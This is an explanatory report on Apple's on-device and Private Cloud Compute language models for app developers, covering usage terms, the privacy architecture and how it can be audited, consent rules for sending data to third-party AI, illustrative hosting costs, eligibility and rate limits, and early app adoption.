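When the model runs on the device, prompts and answers don't have to pass through Apple's servers, so Apple has no central record of them to search for violations. It can examine the app, and the agreement allows it to test submitted apps for security and compatibility. Apple may also learn about problems from users, journalists or the error reports it asks developers to send.

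Server models don't make checking for misuse much easier. Apple designed Private Cloud Compute so that it can't read those requests either, although it can limit how many each user makes. Since Anthropic bills developers directly for Claude, requests to Claude probably bypass Apple. If so, Anthropic is better placed than Apple to notice misuse.

Apple therefore has a better chance of enforcing rules about an app's purpose than rules about individual conversations. A reviewer can easily spot an app that advertises diagnoses, but a general chat app that sometimes gives one could go unnoticed for a long time.

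Apple's acceptable-use requirements are evidence of what developers have agreed to, but much weaker evidence of what their apps do. *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary* (Chung and Badhe, 2026), by two Google employees, describes a method for auditing AI in operating systems that rates privacy controls from 0 to 3. A control that exists only as a policy gets at most 1. For a 3, a company needs evidence that it enforces the control, including tests of cases that should fail and new tests after updates. The paper is about privacy, but the same reasoning applies to acceptable use.

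Chung and Badhe also point out that running a model locally determines only where the computation happens. An app could use the on-device model to summarise a private message and then send the summary to its own server. The framework can't prevent this, so protecting the message depends on other rules and on the developer.

### Mac apps and the command-line model server

Even when the content is harmless, it is sometimes unclear whether Apple permits a use. In macOS 27, Apple added a command called `fm`, which lets people use its models from the command line. Apple introduced it in the conference session *Build AI-powered scripts with the fm CLI and Python SDK*. The command `fm serve` starts a small server on the user's Mac that accepts requests from other programs in the Chat Completions format, which many AI tools already support.

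A developer building a programming tool for the Mac wanted to use this server to add an AI agent. But the command's legal notice forbids people to "programmatically access or use Apple models" through Apple's software unless Apple expressly permits it. The developer asked in the forum thread *Is programmatic use of fm serve from a distributed macOS app permitted?* whether this rules out using the server in an app distributed to other people. The thread shows no reply from Apple.

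A server with a programming interface exists only to receive requests from programs, so Apple must have meant to allow some programmatic use. But the notice requires express permission, and Apple may have intended the command for people's own scripts rather than as a component of other companies' products. Until Apple clarifies this, calling the framework from Swift is the safer choice.

A developer asked in *Can Apple Foundation Models with PCC be used in a Developer ID* whether a Mac app distributed outside the App Store may use Apple's models on Private Cloud Compute, and whether it needs special permission. One developer with 180,000 downloads in the past year complained of being shut out of these server models because of an app's success before 2015. An Apple engineer replied in *I did well on iOS a decade ago* that the on-device model has no download limit, but that only developers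 who meet certain criteria can use Private Cloud Compute.

### The terms for end users

On 9 September 2026, Apple also published rules for the people who use these features, according to *Apple shares more details about Apple Intelligence usage limits and terms* (Mendes, 2026). The features covered include "capabilities powered by Apple Foundation Models". That wording seems broad enough to include features in other companies' apps, although the terms don't explicitly mention outside developers.

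Users may face limits that vary by feature, and Apple can change them at any time. It may also restrict or suspend "unreasonable" use, which includes excessive, abusive, automated, fraudulent and illegal use. To decide what is unreasonable, Apple may consider how many requests someone makes, how often, how complex they are, and how busy the system is. Apple could measure most of these factors without reading the requests. The terms contain no detailed list of forbidden subjects.

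The word "automated" is awkward for developers because it also describes common uses of the models. Apple promotes its command-line tool for scripts, and many apps prepare summaries in the background without waiting for the user to ask. Apple is unlikely to object to ordinary amounts of either. But if an app made so many requests that Apple considered the use unreasonable, under these terms the user could lose access to Apple Intelligence features because of the developer's decision.

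## Do the privacy and cost advantages hold, and did developers take them up?

When Apple released the framework in September 2025, it promised that apps could use the on-device model offline, that users' data would stay private, and that developers would pay nothing to use it. These promises hold for the on-device model but only partly for the server models Apple added in 2026, and they don't cover what an app does with a model's answers.

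### Where the data goes

An app can now send a prompt by three routes.

| | On-device model | Apple's model on Private Cloud Compute | Another company's server model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the prompt goes | It stays on the device | Servers run by Apple or, for some work, Google | The provider's servers |
| Who could read it | The app | The app but, by design, not Apple or Google | The app and the provider |
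| Who pays for the request | Nobody | Apple, up to a daily limit per user | Usually the developer |
| Works offline | Yes | No | No |

The app appears in every column because it writes the prompt and receives the answer, so it can upload either one to its own server even when the model runs on the device. If the feature still works with the internet connection off, the user knows that the model is local, but the app could still upload the prompt or answer when the connection returns.

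Apple's App Review rules cover such uploads. Apps must get consent before collecting user data, even anonymous data, and may collect only what the task needs.

When an app uses Claude, the request goes directly to Anthropic, and Apple sees neither the prompt nor the response (Anthropic's *Apple Foundation Models*). Apple's promises about its own servers therefore don't apply, even though the developer's code looks almost the same as it would with Apple's models. If the developer routes requests through a server of its own, that server can read them too.

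### How Private Cloud Compute protects a request

A server has to read a prompt to answer it, so Apple can't protect these requests the way it protects iMessage, where only the sender and the recipient can read the text. In Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, a technical description from 2024, the company set five requirements instead:

- The servers use the data only to answer the request, then delete it.
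- Technical controls enforce the privacy promises, so they don't depend on staff following a policy.
- Nobody at Apple has special access that could bypass the protections, even during an outage.
- An attacker can't single out one user's requests without attacking the whole system.
- Outside researchers can check all of this.

If the quiz app sends a student's essay to Apple's server model for comment, the phone encrypts the essay so that only a small group of servers, whose certificates it has checked, can decrypt it. A relay run by another company hides the phone's internet address. The load balancer, which distributes requests among the servers, can read only some information about the type of request. One server decrypts the essay, runs the model, returns the comment and deletes the essay. The server has no general logging system and no remote login for staff. It also creates new encryption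 keys for its storage at every restart, which makes anything left there unreadable.

The daily limits seem to conflict with this anonymity, because Apple (2026) told developers in a conference session that requests count against the user's iCloud account. The 2024 design may explain how Apple can do both. Each request carries a single-use credential with a "blind" signature. Apple signs the credential without seeing it, so it can later verify the credential but can't tell whose it is. Apple could therefore limit how many credentials each account gets without linking an account to an essay. However, the description predates the limits, and Apple may count requests another way.

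### How outsiders can check Apple's promises

Apple records every version of the server software in a public log, and nobody can remove an entry without leaving a trace. A phone sends data to a server only after verifying that it runs a logged version. Apple promised to publish each version within 90 days of logging it. A version could therefore handle requests for up to three months before outsiders could inspect it, but Apple couldn't later publish a cleaned-up version in its place.

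Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes the tools it released in October 2024 to help researchers examine the system's security. Researchers can run the server software in a virtual machine on a Mac with at least 16 gigabytes of memory, and can read the source code of some important parts. Apple offers up to $1 million for an attack that lets an outsider run code on the servers with full privileges, and up to $250,000 for one that exposes a user's request data outside the protected system.

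Apple's presenter said in the 2026 session that researchers had "independently verified" the privacy protections. Apple gave outside auditors and selected researchers early access in 2024, but its announcement doesn't include their findings. The security company Trail of Bits reviewed the design before the research tools were public. Its *PCC* (2024) calls the design "far better than many other existing designs", but points out that Apple can keep its promise to retain no data only if it uses the servers to run models and not to train them. Apple says it doesn't train its models on users' private data or interactions.

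In June 2026, Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, which use Nvidia and Intel chips (*Apple's Expanding Private Cloud Compute*). The five requirements stay the same, and Apple's devices still trust only software that Apple has approved. But Apple said the Google servers would be "gradually ramping towards the complete set of protections" during the summer test period, so they lacked some protections at first. Apple uses these servers for its most demanding tasks. According to heise's *Apple releases large cloud model for free to smaller developers*, outside developers can use even the largest server model, so text from their apps may well be sent to the Google servers.

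### Asking permission to use another company's AI

Apple changed its App Review rules on 13 November 2025, according to PPC Land's *Apple tightens App Store age controls and data sharing disclosure*. Apps already had to tell users and get their permission before sharing personal data with third parties. The new wording adds "including with third-party AI". Cult of Mac's *New Apple rules keep apps from sending data to third-party AI* points out that Apple didn't define which technologies count as AI.

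The quiz app would therefore have to ask the student before sending a personal essay to Claude. A vague notice may not be enough. In the forum thread *iOS App Review*, a developer reported repeated rejections under this rule. The reviewers wanted the app to explain what data it sends, name the recipient and ask for permission.

The on-device model shouldn't trigger the rule, because no third party receives the data. Whether Private Cloud Compute does is less clear, since the rule doesn't specify whether Apple's own servers count as a third party. A developer who offered cloud AI and was considering on-device features asked Apple how to describe the combination in the App Store's privacy labels. Apple's staff suggested asking in a different forum (*Privacy, personalization, and App Store expectations*).

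### What a hosted model might cost

Suppose an app has 10,000 users who each make one request a day, or 300,000 requests in a 30-day month. Each request sends 1,000 tokens, about a page of notes, and receives 200 in reply. The prices below are illustrative round numbers, not any provider's actual rates.

| | Tokens per month | Assumed price per million | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to the model | 300 million | $1 | $300 |
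| Received from the model | 60 million | $5 | $300 |
| Total | 360 million | | $600 |

The on-device model would cost the developer nothing. The hosted model costs 6 cents per user per month, or $60,000 a month for a million users. A subscription could easily cover that fee, but covering it is harder for an app that people buy once, because the developer keeps paying for each customer as long as they use the app.

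Conversations cost more because the app usually has to resend the earlier messages with each new one. If the same users made their requests in ten-turn conversations, the app would send 1,000 tokens on the first turn, 2,200 on the second and 11,800 on the tenth. The monthly bill would rise from $600 to $2,220, unless the provider charged less for repeated text.

The on-device model couldn't hold that whole conversation. Its original window of 4,096 tokens would be full after three turns. The 8,192 tokens Apple now gives for newer devices would last six turns, after which the app would have to shorten or discard earlier messages.

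### The costs that remain

Both of Apple's routes require a device that supports Apple Intelligence. For users with older phones, a developer could hide the feature or pay for a hosted model. If a third of the 10,000 users in the first example had older phones, a hosted model for them would still cost the developer $200 a month. Anthropic's package requires the 2027 operating systems but doesn't list Apple Intelligence as a requirement, which suggests it could work on some of these phones.

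Developers also have to test their features whenever Apple changes the model or the filters. The developer of the health app whose summaries stopped working on a test version of iOS 27 paid nothing for the model but still had to find the fault. In 2026, Apple added a framework called Evaluations for testing AI features under varying conditions. It automates part of this testing, but developers still have to decide what a good answer looks like.

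Apple can also withdraw something an app relies on, as it did with adapters. The common interface for other companies' models makes switching easier, but developers still have to retest their prompts and will probably have to pay the new provider.

### Who gets the server model for free

Apple's *Accessing Private Cloud Compute* requires developers who use the service to belong to the App Store Small Business Program, which charges a lower commission to developers with less than $1 million in annual revenue. They must also have "fewer than 2 million first-time app downloads from any of their apps", and Apple must grant their account permission to use the service. Downloads of test versions don't count. Developers who later pass the download limit or leave the programme have six months to move to another model.

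Apple has announced no paid plan for larger developers. In the forum thread *Guidance Around PCC*, the iOS engineer Divya Ravi advised developers to prepare for this before release by using the on-device model where they can, keeping the server model for tasks that need it, and having another company's model ready in case they lose access.

The download limit drew complaints within days. Gruber (2026), who writes the Apple blog Daring Fireball, pointed out that a single popular app disqualifies a developer even if that app doesn't use the server model. He quoted the developer Gui Rambo, whose app ChibiStudio passed 2 million downloads over more than ten years but makes little money. Gruber concluded that the service is for now "primarily a feature for Apple itself to use in Siri AI", and suspected that Apple was worried about server capacity.

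In *I did well on iOS a decade ago*, another long-established developer complained about the same rule, and Apple's engineer suggested filing a feedback report. Another employee added that forum staff don't make policy but that Apple takes these reports "extremely seriously". One participant asked whether a report had ever changed a policy, but the thread contains no answer.

The complaint is strong because Apple's costs depend on how many people use the server model now, and downloads from 2014 are a poor measure of that. Apple already limits each user's requests. A limit based on recent downloads or active users would protect its servers just as well without excluding developers because of old downloads.

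### Limits on each user

Apple hasn't published the size of the daily limit. People with eligible iCloud+ subscriptions will get more access from version 27.3 of the operating systems, including in other companies' apps, according to an Apple support page quoted in *Limits Coming to Apple Intelligence and Siri AI for Those Without iCloud+* (Hackett, 2026). The developer pays nothing, but some users may have to pay to keep using a feature.

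Two developers described reaching the limit in *What signal should drive fallback for PrivateCloudComputeLanguageModel?*. One was building an app that makes quizzes from a user's documents. On a test version of macOS 27, the server refused further requests after 786 in one day. The other reached the limit after about 450 requests on the release version in October 2026 and could use the model again the next morning.

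These numbers are far above what most people would need from one app. The bigger problem was that Apple's status, which should show when a user is close to the limit, still showed normal use after the server had begun rejecting requests. The first developer checked it 1,517 times in a day without seeing a change. An Apple engineer said the team would investigate and suggested sending fewer, longer requests.

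Apple's *Adding server-side intelligence with Private Cloud Compute* recommends switching to the on-device model when the network fails, and the second developer's app also switches when it reaches the limit. This works for short texts, but a 20,000-token document that fits in the server model's context window is too long for the on-device model's, so the app would have to split it first.

### What developers did with the framework

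Apple's September 2025 press release names 21 apps that had adopted the framework. It doesn't give the total number of apps or the number of people who used the new features, so it can't show how widely developers adopted the framework. Six of the apps show the range of uses.

| App | What it does with the model |
|---|---|
| SmartGym | Turns a description of a workout into a routine with sets and rest times, and explains suggested changes |
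| Stoic | Writes an encouraging message after a low mood or poor sleep, and summarises past journal entries |
| VLLO | Suggests background music and stickers for a video |
| Stuff | Turns speech and handwritten notes into separate tasks |
| Signeasy | Summarises documents and answers questions about them |
| OmniFocus 4 | Suggests projects and next steps, such as what to pack for a trip |

Most of these features rework information the app already has, as Apple recommends. The 2025 model couldn't process images, so VLLO combines it with Vision, Apple's image analysis framework, which presumably turns the video into text the model can use. OmniFocus relies more on the model's general knowledge, but mistakes in a packing list do little harm.

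The developers in the press release praise the framework for saving them work. Matt Abras of SmartGym called it "simple to implement", and Austin Blake said it let him launch Stuff's speech and handwriting features in one release. Tim Davison of CellWalk singled out the reliable structured data, which comes from guided generation. Apple chose these developers and their quotations, so their praise is evidence of what the framework can do but not of the average developer's experience. The free package that copies the framework's interface for use with other models is a more independent sign that programmers like the design.

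Opinions of the model itself were more mixed. Dave Verwer's *Foundation Model Comparison* tested it on a long entry from Samuel Pepys's diary, asking for a first-person summary in under 50 words. Apple's model used 49 words. Two open models of similar size, Gemma 3n and Qwen 2.5, used 63 and 76, and Anthropic's much larger Claude Sonnet 4 used 86. Length limits matter in an app because the text has to fit on the screen.

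The summary was less impressive as an account of the day. It mentions "a meeting with colleagues" that isn't in the diary and leaves out the letter to Parliament that set off the celebrations. Verwer's ratings mainly measured how well the format was followed, and he used only one prompt, so his test provides little evidence about accuracy in general.

According to heise, developers with more demanding tasks turned to OpenAI and other companies because Apple's models were behind. Apple is offering free access to its larger server model partly to win them back. In June 2026, an iOS engineer at the app agency NineTwoThree called that year's changes a possible "new window of opportunity" after two years of delays, during which the European Union got almost none of Apple's AI features (NineTwoThree's *WWDC 2026 and AI* (2026)). The agency builds apps for clients, so it has a commercial interest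 in developers adopting the new tools.
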